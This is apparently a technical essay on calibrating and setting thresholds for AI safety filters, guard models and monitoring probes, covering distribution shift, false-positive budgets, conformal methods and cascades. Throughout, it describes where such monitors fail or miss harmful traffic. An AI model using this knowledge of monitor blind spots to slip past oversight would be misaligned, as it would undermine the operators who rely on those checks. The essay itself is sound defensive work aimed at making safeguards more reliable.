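Prevalence can be estimated even with a biased or badly calibrated filter, as long as $r$ and $f$ differ. With $r$ at 84 percent and $f$ at 16 percent, a filter that flags 17.3 percent of the new traffic implies a prevalence of about 2 percent. This estimate needs the old labels, because unlabelled texts alone can't distinguish bias in the filter from a change in prevalence. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) uses the same assumption to estimate how badly calibrated a model has become.

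The formula's output does not show when the assumption is false. Suppose the prevalence is 2 percent but the security company's texts have replaced the old benign ones. The filter now flags 32 percent of the traffic, and the formula estimates the prevalence at about 24 percent. An engineer who trusted that estimate would shift the offset by −1.2, but the correct shift would be −3.9 if the only change were a fall in prevalence to 2 percent.

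A change in the mix of texts is harder to track because texts with the same score needn't be equally dangerous. A question about killing a computer process and a veiled threat might both score 12. If the question becomes more common, a text scoring 12 is less likely to be dangerous than before, even though neither text's label has changed. Wu and Resnick (2024) make the general argument in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*. They also simulated estimating a new prevalence under the wrong assumption. In their simulated changes of mix, they deliberately kept the probability of a positive label at each score fixed.

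| What changed | Classifier | True new share | Estimate if scores within each class are stable | Estimate if the meaning of each score is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Strong | 60% | 60% | 53% |
| Prevalence | Weak | 60% | 61% | 24% |
| Mix | Strong | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Mix | Weak | 33% | 98% | 33% |

The wrong assumption throws the estimate off by a few points when the classifier is strong, but can make it useless when the classifier is weak. Good discrimination therefore helps even with a problem that seems to be purely about calibration.

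The relaxed policy changes what a score means without changing any score, so monitoring the scores could not detect the change. No slope and offset would fit the new policy exactly, because the corrected probability can no longer exceed 50 percent. The AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.78 because many texts that the guard was trained to rank high are now benign. An operator who has changed the policy needs new labels and may need a different guard.

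### Why unlabelled traffic can't guarantee calibration

Afrin and Shihab prove that no procedure can guarantee calibration on new traffic using only old labels and new unlabelled texts. For example, the new traffic might be a single message, sent many times, always with the same score. In one case 25 percent of the senders mean harm, and in another 75 percent do. The available data are identical in both cases, so any procedure returns the same probability in both. An answer of 50 percent is off by 25 points in either case, and any other answer is off by more in one of them.

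Even an engineer who knows the new prevalence can't tell from the scores alone whether they are still calibrated. In another of their constructions, half the texts score 25 percent and half score 75 percent, and on the old traffic those scores match the actual rates of harmful text. On one kind of new traffic they still match, so the calibration error is zero. On another, 75 percent of the texts scored 25 percent are harmful, as are 25 percent of those scored 75 percent, so the error is 50 points. Both kinds of traffic have the same distribution of scores, and half the texts in each are harmful.

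The second case is contrived, since a guard rarely reverses its whole ranking, but the proof only has to show that unlabelled data alone can't rule out such cases. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a matching result for accuracy. Without restrictions on the classifier, an engineer can work out its accuracy on new traffic only if assumptions about the shift already determine each new text's class probabilities. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) likewise calls the problem underspecified without such assumptions. Label shift is one such assumption, and the problem is solvable when it holds.

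### An audit of LLM judges

Afrin and Shihab also measured how often a correction fitted on one task fails on another. Their thirteen judges were eight open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, four others with 7 to 9 billion, and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges graded answers to 40 questions in each of eight domains, including mathematics, code and summarisation. The labels recorded whether each answer was correct, not whether it was harmful. The judges wrote out their probabilities as numbers, so the scores didn't come from logits.

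For each ordered pair of domains, they fitted corrections to 24 answers from one domain and tested them on 24 from the other. Repeating this with answers from a second model brought the total to 1,176 transfers. The table covers the 448 primary transfers, which involve the eight smaller judges. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Before correction, the Brier score averaged 0.414.

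| Correction | Source of the labels | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | One other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt, then unlabelled prior correction | One other domain | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature | All seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature | New domain, 16 answers | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt | New domain, 16 answers | −0.136 | 12% |

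The transferred Platt fit has a failure rate of 34 percent and the new-domain temperature 9 percent, but the two differ in both the type of correction and the source of the labels. Changing either one alone closes most of the gap. Dropping the offset but keeping the old labels lowers the failure rate from 34 to 13 percent, and keeping the offset but using labels from the new domain lowers it to 12 percent. The offset probably transfers poorly because it carries over the share of correct answers in the old domain, which differs a lot between, say, code and reading comprehension. These rates are rough, with a 95 percent interval of 18 to 48 percent for the transferred Platt fit and 0 to 24 percent for the new-domain temperature.

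Temperature scaling did little better than giving every answer a probability of 50 percent, which has a Brier score of exactly 0.25. The best correction in the table lowers the average to 0.243. These judges ranked answers poorly, and a high temperature helped mainly by pulling extreme scores towards the middle.

A correction fitted on another domain is riskier for a better judge because its scores are already good. The four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters started with an average score of 0.299 (lower is better). Platt scaling from another domain made them slightly worse on average and failed in 55 percent of transfers, while Platt scaling on sixteen answers from the new domain improved their score by 0.118. Claude started at 0.232. The correction from another domain worsened its score by 0.052, and the one from the new domain improved it by the same amount. Claude is a single judge,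 so this comparison is only suggestive.

The prior correction fitted without labels was the EM method, which assumes that only prevalence changes. It was the only method that did harm on average, though the interval for its effect includes zero. In a simulation where only the share of correct answers changed, it lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214. Knowing the true shares would have lowered it to 0.173. Since the method helped in the simulation but not on average in the real tasks, those tasks evidently differ in more than prevalence.

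Importance weighting is designed for a change in the mix. It gives each old text a weight $w(x)$, equal to how much more common that text is in the new traffic, and fits the correction to the weighted sample. If each text keeps its chance of being harmful, the weighted old loss equals the new loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\,w(x)\,\ell\,]$$

Weighting the old questions to represent the new ones lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256 in a simulation designed to require it, but changed nothing on the real tasks. There, a classifier could tell questions from different domains apart almost perfectly, so no weighting could make the old questions represent the new ones. A filter applied to a new language or message format may have the same problem.

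Better probabilities didn't guarantee better decisions either. The Platt fit described earlier, which raised the decision cost from 0.507 to 0.728, used labels pooled from the other seven domains.

The impossibility proof also applies to harm filters, because it doesn't depend on what the label means. But the failure rates may differ. A good guard model ranks texts far better than these judges ranked answers, and most filters see a smaller change in a month than the move from mathematics to summarisation. However, harmful texts are much rarer than wrong answers, so their prevalence can change by a factor of ten when a new source of traffic arrives. *CorrectGuard* (2026) is a closer case, since its models estimate whether a security guardrail's verdict is correct. On 13 datasets held out from training, the best combination still had an average ECE of 20.6 percent.

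### A false-positive target on a second benchmark

Weng and colleagues tested a transfer with harm labels. They corrected the scores of seven vision-language models on UnsafeBench, an image-safety benchmark, then applied the same corrections and thresholds to HoliSafe-Bench, where the label depends on the combination of an image and a user's query. Each threshold flagged at most 5 percent of safe training inputs. One version used the best single wording of the instructions, and the other averaged the probabilities from all fifteen wordings before correcting them.

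| Measure | One wording: UnsafeBench | One wording: HoliSafe | Average of 15: UnsafeBench | Average of 15: HoliSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.546 | 0.680 | 0.566 | 0.651 |
| ECE | 4.2% | 13.3% | 4.9% | 9.7% |
| Safe inputs flagged | 5.1% | 19.5% | 6.0% | 17.4% |
| Unsafe inputs caught | 28.3% | 44.8% | 29.7% | 40.7% |

The correction did improve the probabilities, even on the second benchmark, where it lowered the log loss of the fifteen-wording average from 0.743 to 0.651. But the transferred single wording was hardly better than giving every input the training prevalence, which would have scored 0.685.

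The false-positive rate was more than three times its target, and calibration couldn't have prevented this. For the average of fifteen wordings, every model's fitted slope was positive, and Weng and colleagues found that the corrected and raw filters agreed on all 127,428 decisions at matching thresholds.

Prevalence can't explain the failure, because a false-positive rate doesn't depend on it. The share of unsafe inputs was also similar on the two benchmarks, at 38 and 43 percent. Recall rose along with false positives, which suggests that scores were generally higher on HoliSafe. A stricter threshold would remove the extra false positives, but at a true 5 percent false-positive rate, the uncorrected average of fifteen wordings would have caught 21 percent of unsafe inputs on HoliSafe, compared with 27 percent on UnsafeBench. Part of the loss in performance therefore came from how the scores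 ranked the inputs, which no offset can change.

No single adjustment would have suited all seven models. When scores were averaged over the fifteen wordings, the false-positive rate on HoliSafe was 2.6 percent for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 27.0 percent for the 30-billion-parameter version.

### When the operator changes the wording

Rewriting the guard's instructions can shift the scores even if the traffic stays the same. Weng and colleagues measured wide variation across fifteen wordings, which came mostly from small differences in phrasing. The wordings fell into three groups according to whether they allowed an explanation after the label, and 87 percent of the variance was between wordings in the same group.

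The models were wrong most often on the inputs whose scores varied most. For Qwen3-VL-8B on UnsafeBench, the error rate averaged over wordings was 17 percent for the most stable tenth of inputs and 46 percent for the least stable tenth. The least stable tenth had the higher error rate for every model on both benchmarks.

Averaging over wordings reduces this instability and requires no labels. The uncorrected average had a lower log loss than the best single wording in 13 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Three wordings typically gave 60 percent of the improvement, and seven gave 83 percent. But averaging multiplies the number of queries, and the best single wording did slightly better when there were enough labels from the right source.

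Weng and colleagues also cite a text-only result from *Safety-Flag*. After the policy was paraphrased, models still leaned the same way, towards "safe" or "unsafe", in 11 of 12 cases, but a model's false-alarm rate could change by as much as 48 percentage points. An engineer who rewords the policy can therefore probably still rely on the direction of the lean, but not on the size of the old offset. It makes sense to store the exact instructions with the fitted constants and to refit whenever the instructions or the model changes.

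### Curated prompts and real users

Operators often have curated benchmark prompts before they have labelled traffic, and thresholds set on benchmark prompts can fail on real traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that use a chatbot's internal signals to spot jailbreak prompts. They set thresholds to flag 5 percent of benign prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to benign prompts from real users in ToxicChat. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6 and 27.2 percent of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the chatbot.

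The thresholds were set on only 200 prompts, so chance alone could raise the false positive rate to about 9 percent, but chance doesn't explain the rest. MTK thresholds set on equally small samples from ToxicChat produced fewer false positives than those set on Dolly. With a larger ToxicChat sample of about 1,000 prompts, MTK's false positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2 and 5.4 percent. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, another set of real conversations, than from Dolly to either.

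MTK also failed because it scores a prompt by comparing it with stored examples, and some of its benign examples came from Dolly. New Dolly prompts therefore received especially safe scores, so a threshold set on them was too low for other traffic. An operator can make the same mistake by setting a guard model's threshold on a benchmark when the guard was trained on part of the same benchmark.

Some changes of source affect a fitted threshold much less. In *ConformalGuard*, a threshold meant to flag 1 percent of legitimate emails from one archive flagged 2.1 percent from another with BERT, a small language model, as the classifier, and 0.6 percent with Claude. Twice the target may still be too much for a busy mail server, but it is well below the fivefold excess in the worst MTK case.

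### How many labels a refit needs

If a classifier still ranks inputs correctly after the traffic changes, a few labeled examples can be enough to restore its decisions. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example from a small diagnostic. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to tell permitted from prohibited actions while the model was judging them. They then applied the probe, with its weights frozen, while the model was choosing what to do. The probe still ranked actions almost perfectly, but its old threshold had become useless. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on permitted and on prohibited actions, is 50 percent for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

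| Model | AUROC | Balanced accuracy: old threshold | New threshold | New slope and offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | 50.0% | 97.2% | 95.8% |
| Gemma3-27B | 1.000 | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.997 | 52.1% | 92.4% | 93.8% |

Each refit used 24 labelled states. The last two columns are nearly equal because the two methods differ only in where they place the threshold. But the conditions were favourable, because the labelled states came from the same set of scenarios as the test states and the table shows selected layers of each model.

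Harm filters can need equally large threshold changes. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a classifier for malicious prompts on datasets it had not been trained on. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, a difference of 5.6 in log-odds. Using 0.5 for every dataset lowered F1 by 17 points on one and by less than one point on others. The classifier still ranked prompts fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.867 across the datasets that contained both malicious and benign prompts.

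Sixteen labels were enough in the judge audit, but they would usually be too few on ordinary traffic. If 2 percent of messages are harmful, a random sample of sixteen contains no harmful message 72 percent of the time. When that happens, the best-fitting offset is minus infinity, and the filter flags nothing. The engineer would have to label about 800 random messages to find sixteen harmful ones, or collect harmful examples deliberately.

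Checking for excess false positives takes much less labeling because it needs only benign texts, and nearly every random message is benign. Suppose an operator labels enough messages to find 100 benign ones and raises an alarm if the filter has flagged at least 12 of them. The alarm would go off about 0.4 percent of the time if the filter's false positive rate were still at its 5 percent target, and more than 90 percent of the time if the rate had drifted to 17 percent.

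Proving that the transferred probabilities are badly calibrated takes far more labels. Afrin and Shihab derived a test that almost never rejects a good correction, but with 1,024 labels from each domain it detected only 13 percent of the bad ones. The difference in accuracy between the old and new domains was only weakly related to whether Platt scaling would fail. The Brier score of the raw probabilities on sixteen new answers was a better predictor. Afrin and Shihab conclude that a team with few labels should use them to refit the correction.

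With so few labels, the engineer might keep the old slope and refit only the offset. The judge audit didn't test this with labels from the new domain, but we can estimate the effect from the security company's texts. If half the texts are harmful, refitting only the offset gives $z/3 - 4.5$, while a full refit gives $z/4 - 3.4$. Both put the 0.5 threshold at a raw score of 13.5, so they flag the same texts. But the old slope makes the probabilities slightly too extreme. A text with a raw score of 18 gets 82 percent, though its true chance of being harmful is 75 or 76 percent.

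## Choosing the threshold of a deployed filter

The operator of a deployed filter can choose its threshold in two ways. One is to calibrate the scores and derive the threshold from how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative. The other is to decide what share of benign texts the filter may flag, and find the raw score that keeps the filter within that limit.

### Costs and false-positive budgets

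Suppose a text has a probability $p$ of being harmful. Letting it through has an expected cost of $p$ times the cost of a miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of $1-p$ times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is at least as cheap when

$$p \;\ge\; \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

With equal costs the threshold is 0.5. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, it is 0.01.

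The operator can instead limit false positives to a fixed rate, say 1 percent, by scoring a sample of benign texts and raising the threshold on the raw score until only that share is flagged. This requires no harmful examples, probabilities or estimates of how bad each kind of error is.

An operator can choose the threshold by setting a budget or by weighing the two kinds of error. The available filters are the same either way, because a correction with a positive slope only moves the threshold. Each raw threshold corresponds to one corrected probability, so it is the best choice for one ratio between the weight given to missed harmful texts and the weight given to wrongly flagged harmless ones. An operator who sets a budget therefore also sets this ratio, perhaps without noticing.

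In the running example, the correction was $z/3 - 4$ when half the texts were harmful. If only 1 percent are harmful, the offset falls by $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$, and the correction becomes $z/3 - 8.6$. The table shows four thresholds on this traffic.

| Raw threshold | Corrected probability | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Benign flagged | Harmful caught | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
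| 12.0 | 0.01 | 99 | 16% | 84% | 5% |
| 20.0 | 0.13 | 7 | 1% | 37% | 27% |
| 24.5 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.1% | 14% | 58% |
| 25.8 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.05% | 10% | 67% |

An engineer who calibrates the scores and leaves the threshold at 0.5 gets a filter that misses 90 percent of harmful texts. The calibration is correct, but 0.5 is the right threshold only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and few operators of safety filters would say they are. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the right threshold is again a raw score of 12, as it was when half the texts were harmful and the two errors were equally bad. The filter then catches 84 percent of harmful texts, but 19 of every 20 texts it flags are harmless.

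A fixed limit on the false-alarm rate implies a different weighting of misses and false alarms as the share of harmful traffic changes. If the limit is 1 percent and 1 percent of the traffic is harmful, the implied weighting makes a miss 7 times as bad as a false alarm. If half the traffic is harmful, the same limit makes a false alarm 14 times as bad as a miss.

With a limited sample, the two methods can give slightly different thresholds. Platt scaling fits one line to all the labelled texts, and that line may fit poorly at the extreme scores, where the threshold falls when the false-positive limit is strict. An operator who has promised a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent should count the benign texts above the threshold instead of relying on the fitted line.

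Costs can also guide the choice between models, but only after each model has a suitable threshold. *Safety-Flag* compares its six general-purpose models by the cost

$$R = (1-\pi)\cdot\text{false-positive rate} + \pi\lambda\cdot\text{miss rate}$$

where $\pi$ is the prevalence and $\lambda$ is the cost of a miss in false alarms. At a prevalence of 1 percent, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest cost for every $\lambda$ tested, up to 10. But with $\lambda = 1$ its cost is 0.10, while a filter that flagged nothing would cost 0.01. Flagging nothing would be cheaper in all five of the combinations of prevalence and cost in which OLMo comes first. The comparison uses each model's default verdicts, which are far too ready to flag when harm is rare. A fairer comparison would first move each model's threshold to suit the costs and prevalence.

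### How many benign texts a budget needs

Suppose the operator ranks $n$ benign texts by score and sets the threshold so that exactly $k$ of them are above it. The true false-positive rate could still exceed the budget $\alpha$ by bad luck in the sample. For continuous scores, the probability of this is

$$P(\text{true rate}>\alpha)=\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{n-j}$$

With $k=0$ the formula reduces to $(1-\alpha)^n$, which falls below 5 percent at 299 texts for a 1 percent budget and at 2,995 texts for a 0.1 percent budget. The number of texts needed is roughly three divided by the budget.

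Those are the smallest samples that can support 95 percent confidence, and with them the operator must set the threshold above the score of every benign text in the sample. A larger sample allows a lower threshold. The table gives the number of flags allowed and the recall in the running example at such a threshold's average false-positive rate.

| Benign texts, 1% budget | Benign texts, 0.1% budget | Flags allowed | Recall, 1% budget | Recall, 0.1% budget |
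|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 2,995 | 0 | 24% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 4 | 28% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 38 | 34% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 83 | 35% | 13% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | – | 37% | 14% |

For a 1 percent budget, a few thousand labelled texts are enough to recover most of the lost recall. A budget ten times as strict needs about ten times as many texts, so labelling becomes expensive at 0.1 percent.

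A developer can avoid the labelling by limiting the share of all traffic that the filter flags. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a classifier that Anthropic built to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set its threshold so that it refused 0.1 percent of WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations. False positives can't outnumber flags, so a filter that flags a share $q$ of the traffic has a false-positive rate of at most $q/(1-\pi)$.

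The shortcut of limiting all flags, instead of only false positives, lowers recall when harmful texts make up much of what the filter flags. In the running example, where 1 percent of texts are harmful, limiting all flags to 0.1 percent of texts sets the raw threshold at 26.7. The filter then catches 7 percent of harmful texts, half as many as it would catch with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. Requests about weapons of mass destruction presumably make up much less than 1 percent of WildChat, so Anthropic probably loses little recall. But an operator who resets the threshold this way during an attack would raise it when more of the traffic is harmful.

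Confidence limits also help interpret published rates. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the previous generation of Anthropic's system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly sampled conversations. If that means 19 extra refusals, the 95 percent limits are about 0.23 and 0.59 percent. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05 percent for the final version of the new system on production traffic. That improvement is too large to be sampling error.

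The false-positive budget also has to account for how often the filter runs. A guard that checks a reply after every sentence has many chances to raise a false alarm. With ten independent checks, each with a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it would interrupt almost 10 percent of benign replies. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* tested ResponseGuard this way at a threshold of 0.5. The guard stopped 95.0 percent of harmful replies before they finished, but it also interrupted 28.5 percent of benign ones. To apply the budget to whole replies, an operator can set the threshold using the highest score each benign reply reaches at any check.

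### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn a sample of past scores into a guarantee about new ones. In the version that *ConformalGuard* applies to email filters, each new text $x$ gets a p-value based on its rank among $n$ benign texts:

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{\text{benign texts scoring at least as high as }x\}}{n+1}$$

The filter flags the text if its p-value $p(x)$ is at most the false-positive budget $\alpha$. For example, if 4 of 999 benign texts score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 0.005, and a filter with a 1 percent budget flags it. The false-positive rate is at most $\alpha$ on average if the old and new benign texts are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Texts drawn at random from the same traffic are exchangeable.

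In the running example at 1 percent prevalence, a text with a p-value of 0.01 has a 13 percent chance of being harmful, so the p-value is not a probability of harm. Multiplying all the scores by a positive slope and adding an offset leaves every p-value unchanged, because p-values depend only on the ranks of the scores.

The guarantee holds on average over possible benign samples, which is weaker than the 95 percent confidence in the previous table. A sample of 99 texts is enough to meet the guarantee for a 1 percent false-positive budget, but the resulting filter has a 37 percent chance of exceeding that budget. In *ConformalGuard*'s tests with BERT, the false-positive rate averaged 0.6 percent with either 100 or 1,000 benign emails, but its standard deviation fell from 0.6 to 0.2 percentage points with the larger sample. *ConformalGuard* recommends using at least 1,000.

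The main comparison, at a target of 1 percent, was between a conformal threshold set using 2,000 legitimate emails and a threshold chosen on separate validation data. Temperature scaling before choosing the validation threshold made no difference for any of the three models.

| Model | Distinct scores | Validation threshold: false positives | Recall | Conformal threshold: false positives | Recall |
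|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Claude's 4 percent is too far above the target to be chance, because the validation data contained 1,705 legitimate emails. The likely cause is tied scores, since the filter has to flag every email that shares the threshold score. The conformal rule includes ties when it counts the validation emails that score at least as high as a new one, so it raises the threshold to the next score. An operator could get the same protection by counting how many validation emails the chosen threshold flags.

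GPT-4o's scores took too few distinct values to set the threshold precisely. No threshold gave a false positive rate close to 1 percent, so the conformal rule chose one with a rate of 0.1 percent and lost a third of the recall. Sampling GPT-4o's answer three times and averaging the scores produced 105 distinct values, and recall rose to 73.2 percent with a false positive rate of 0.5 percent.

Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, studied the role of calibration. Their classifier decides which inputs a simple model can handle in place of one that needs more compute, so it is not a guard model. An input counts as unsafe if the simple model's error exceeds the other model's by more than a set tolerance. They choose a threshold on held-out data so that, with 90 percent confidence, at most a share $\alpha$ of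 the inputs sent to the simple model are unsafe. For example, if none of 300 such inputs is unsafe, the upper limit on the true share is 0.76 percent.

This guarantee doesn't require calibrated scores, since it comes from counting unsafe inputs above each threshold. Recalibration cut the average ECE from 18 to 6 percent but changed the share of inputs sent to the cheap model by at most 2.5 points. Uddin and colleagues still recommend it because they find it makes the threshold more stable. But rescaling a fixed set of scores with a positive slope and an offset can't change which inputs pass, so any real difference must come from something else, such as a correction that merges scores or a refitted classifier.

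The results were less reliable at strict settings than the guarantee suggests. The share of unsafe inputs should exceed the target in at most 10 percent of cases. It did so in 21 percent of cases when the target was a 10 percent share, and in 7 to 12 percent when the target was looser. Uddin and colleagues attribute this to the small number of inputs above strict thresholds. Their search procedure may also contribute, because it starts with the lowest threshold and moves up until one passes the test, and each new threshold is another chance to pass by luck. The statistical rule they cite requires the search to stop at the first failure. An operator can follow it by starting at a strict threshold with plenty of examples above it, then lowering the threshold only as long as each step passes.

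### Where calibrated probabilities help

Calibration saves work when the threshold has to change. If the relative seriousness of false positives and false negatives changes, the formula gives the new threshold, and if only prevalence changes, a new offset is enough. Suppose harmful texts rise from 1 to 5 percent of the traffic in the running example and both kinds of error are equally serious. The offset rises by 1.65, which lowers the raw threshold from 25.8 to 20.8 and raises recall from 10 to 32 percent. An operator with a false-positive budget would leave the threshold alone. That is right if the budget reflects a promise to users, but wrong if it was chosen to balance the two kinds of error at the old prevalence.

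Calibrated scores are also easier to combine. Suppose two filters each give a text a 10 percent chance of being harmful, at a prevalence of 1 percent. If their scores are independent among harmful texts and among benign ones, Bayes' rule gives

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \operatorname{logit}(p_1)+\operatorname{logit}(p_2)-\operatorname{logit}(\pi)$$

and the combined chance is 55 percent. If the second filter only duplicates the first, the chance is still 10 percent. Real filters fall somewhere in between, so an operator with texts scored by both would do better to fit one slope for each filter and a shared offset. That fit works directly on the raw scores. Calibrating each filter separately is most useful when no such joint sample exists.

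For a review queue, adding up the calibrated probabilities predicts how many harmful texts it contains. Probabilities also show which texts are worth a reviewer's time. If a review costs $r$ and always gives the right answer, it is the cheapest option when

$$\frac{r}{C_{\text{miss}}} < p < 1-\frac{r}{C_{\text{false alarm}}}$$

Suppose the operator assigns a loss of 1 to a false alarm, 10 to a miss and 0.2 to a review. The operator should then pass texts whose probability of harm is below 2 percent, block those above 80 percent and send the rest to reviewers. In the running example at 1 percent prevalence, reviewers would see about 9,450 of every 100,000 texts. The total loss would be about 4,500, compared with 7,200 for the best single threshold without review. Most of the reduction comes from texts with a modest chance of harm, which are too risky to pass unchecked but too likely to be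 benign to block.

*ConformalGuard* builds a similar set of steps from p-values. It clears emails with p-values above 0.10, sends those between 0.01 and 0.10 to an analyst and those between 0.005 and 0.01 to a specialist, and automatically blocks the rest. Staff can undo these blocks. The limits control how many legitimate emails reach each step, but a manager can't use them to judge whether the reviews are worth their cost, because they don't show how many harmful emails are in the queue.

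### Cascades and deferral

A cascade replaces the human reviewer with a larger model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Its first stage is a probe that reads the chatbot's internal activations. The system passes texts that score at or below a lower threshold, flags those at or above an upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash for 8 percent of texts gave a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide.

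Kramár and colleagues set the probe's own threshold by minimising a weighted sum of false positives and misses on validation data, with the largest weight on false positives for ordinary, unrelated texts. This method needs no calibration because it searches for the threshold directly on the probe's scores.

Anthropic's two-stage cascade sends a text to the second stage only if the first stage flags it, so the second stage can't catch anything the first one misses. A false alarm in the first stage leads to one extra check, not a refusal, so the cost formula gives a low threshold there. Cunningham and colleagues set it low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal attack tests. They set the second stage, which makes the final decision, to flag 0.1 percent of WildChat when used alone. About 10 percent of traffic reached the second stage. The first-stage model costs about a third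 as much to run as the second, but it checks all traffic, so it accounted for 77 percent of the total cost.

In general, if the small model costs $s$ per text, the large one costs $l$, and the cascade defers a share $d$ of texts, the cascade is cheaper than using the large model for everything when

$$s + d\,l < l \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad d < 1-\frac{s}{l}$$

*UCCI* (2026), which studies routing ordinary questions between two language models, measured 47 milliseconds per query for a 4-billion-parameter model and 142 for a 12-billion-parameter one. Running the smaller model first is faster than always using the larger one if fewer than two thirds of queries are passed on to the larger model.

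The most relevant test on guard models is *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, presented at ICML in 2026. It covers 18 models from the Granite Guardian, Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and GuardReasoner families on 10 benchmarks. The models' ECE ranged from 6 to 28 percent before correction. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling or isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises, brought it below 2.5 percent in most cases. A cascade in which a 2-billion-parameter guard deferred some texts to an 8-billion-parameter one came within one percentage point of the larger guard's accuracy and cut the inference cost by 55 percent. If cost is proportional to model size, the smaller guard deferred about a fifth of the texts.

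That saving may not come from calibration. As in a review queue, temperature scaling doesn't change which fifth of the texts the guard is least confident about, so the cascade would defer the same ones without it. An offset can change which texts the cascade defers, and that could matter a great deal for a guard that strongly favors one label, but two freely chosen thresholds on the raw scores could make the same change.

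Isotonic regression can leave fewer thresholds to choose from for deferral, because it gives all the scores on one step of its fitted function the same probability. In tests on confidence that small language models stated in words, *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* found that it reduced the number of distinct levels from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and to one in the worst cases. Platt scaling kept every level in all 22 combinations of model and task.

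*UCCI* favours isotonic regression, which gave an ECE of 3 percent, compared with 8 percent for temperature scaling and 12 percent without correction. The paper attributes this advantage to non-monotone errors, but isotonic regression can't fix those either, because the function it fits never decreases. The advantage more likely comes from the function's flexible shape. The ECE figures were also measured on the calibration set, which favours a flexible method over one that fits a single constant.

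*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu et al., 2026) uses a Platt-scaled risk score to help decide how firmly to intervene when an AI agent plans to use tools. Fixed rules flag dangerous steps, such as deleting files. If exactly one critical rule fires, the system blocks the plan when its calibrated risk is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user to confirm it. Adding the risk score moved 35 of 128 test plans from confirmation to blocking, and blocking was the correct label for all 35.

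Platt scaling lowered the ECE from 8.5 to 1.3 percent. Hossain and colleagues give the lowest ECE as one reason for choosing it, but their results show 1.2 percent for isotonic regression. A difference of 0.1 points is too small to separate the two methods on 128 plans sorted into 15 bins. A better reason to prefer Platt scaling is that it has only two constants to fit, and both methods were fitted on only 60 plans.

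The test is also too small to establish a false-positive rate. The system intervened on one of the 25 safe plans, a rate of 4 percent with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.1 to 20 percent. The plans came from nine templates, so real plans could give different results. Changing the thresholds hardly affected which unsafe plans the system caught, because the rules caught nearly all of those. The thresholds mainly determined whether the system blocked a plan or asked for confirmation.

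### What makers of filters document

OpenAI's free moderation service returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each of 13 categories. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". It also warns that OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service, so policies that rely on the scores "may need recalibration over time".

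Kivlichan's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, which announced the current model, describes its scores as calibrated and says they will be significantly more consistent across future models. The guide's warning is the safer basis for planning. Even perfectly calibrated scores would refer to OpenAI's policies and test data, and a developer may have a different policy or prevalence of harmful content.

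OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. It gives no thresholds, false-positive rates or recall. A developer can't work out a threshold from these areas, because each one summarises performance across all thresholds and depends on how common that harm was in the test set.

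Smaller vendors give more direct advice. Unitary's *How to select thresholds* states that the company's scores are uncalibrated and recommends choosing a separate threshold for each class, based on the customer's own data and risk tolerance. It defines the overall optimum as the threshold with the fewest false positives and false negatives, which matches the cost formula when both errors have equal costs. It suggests a lower threshold for customers who care more about misses, which also follows from the formula.

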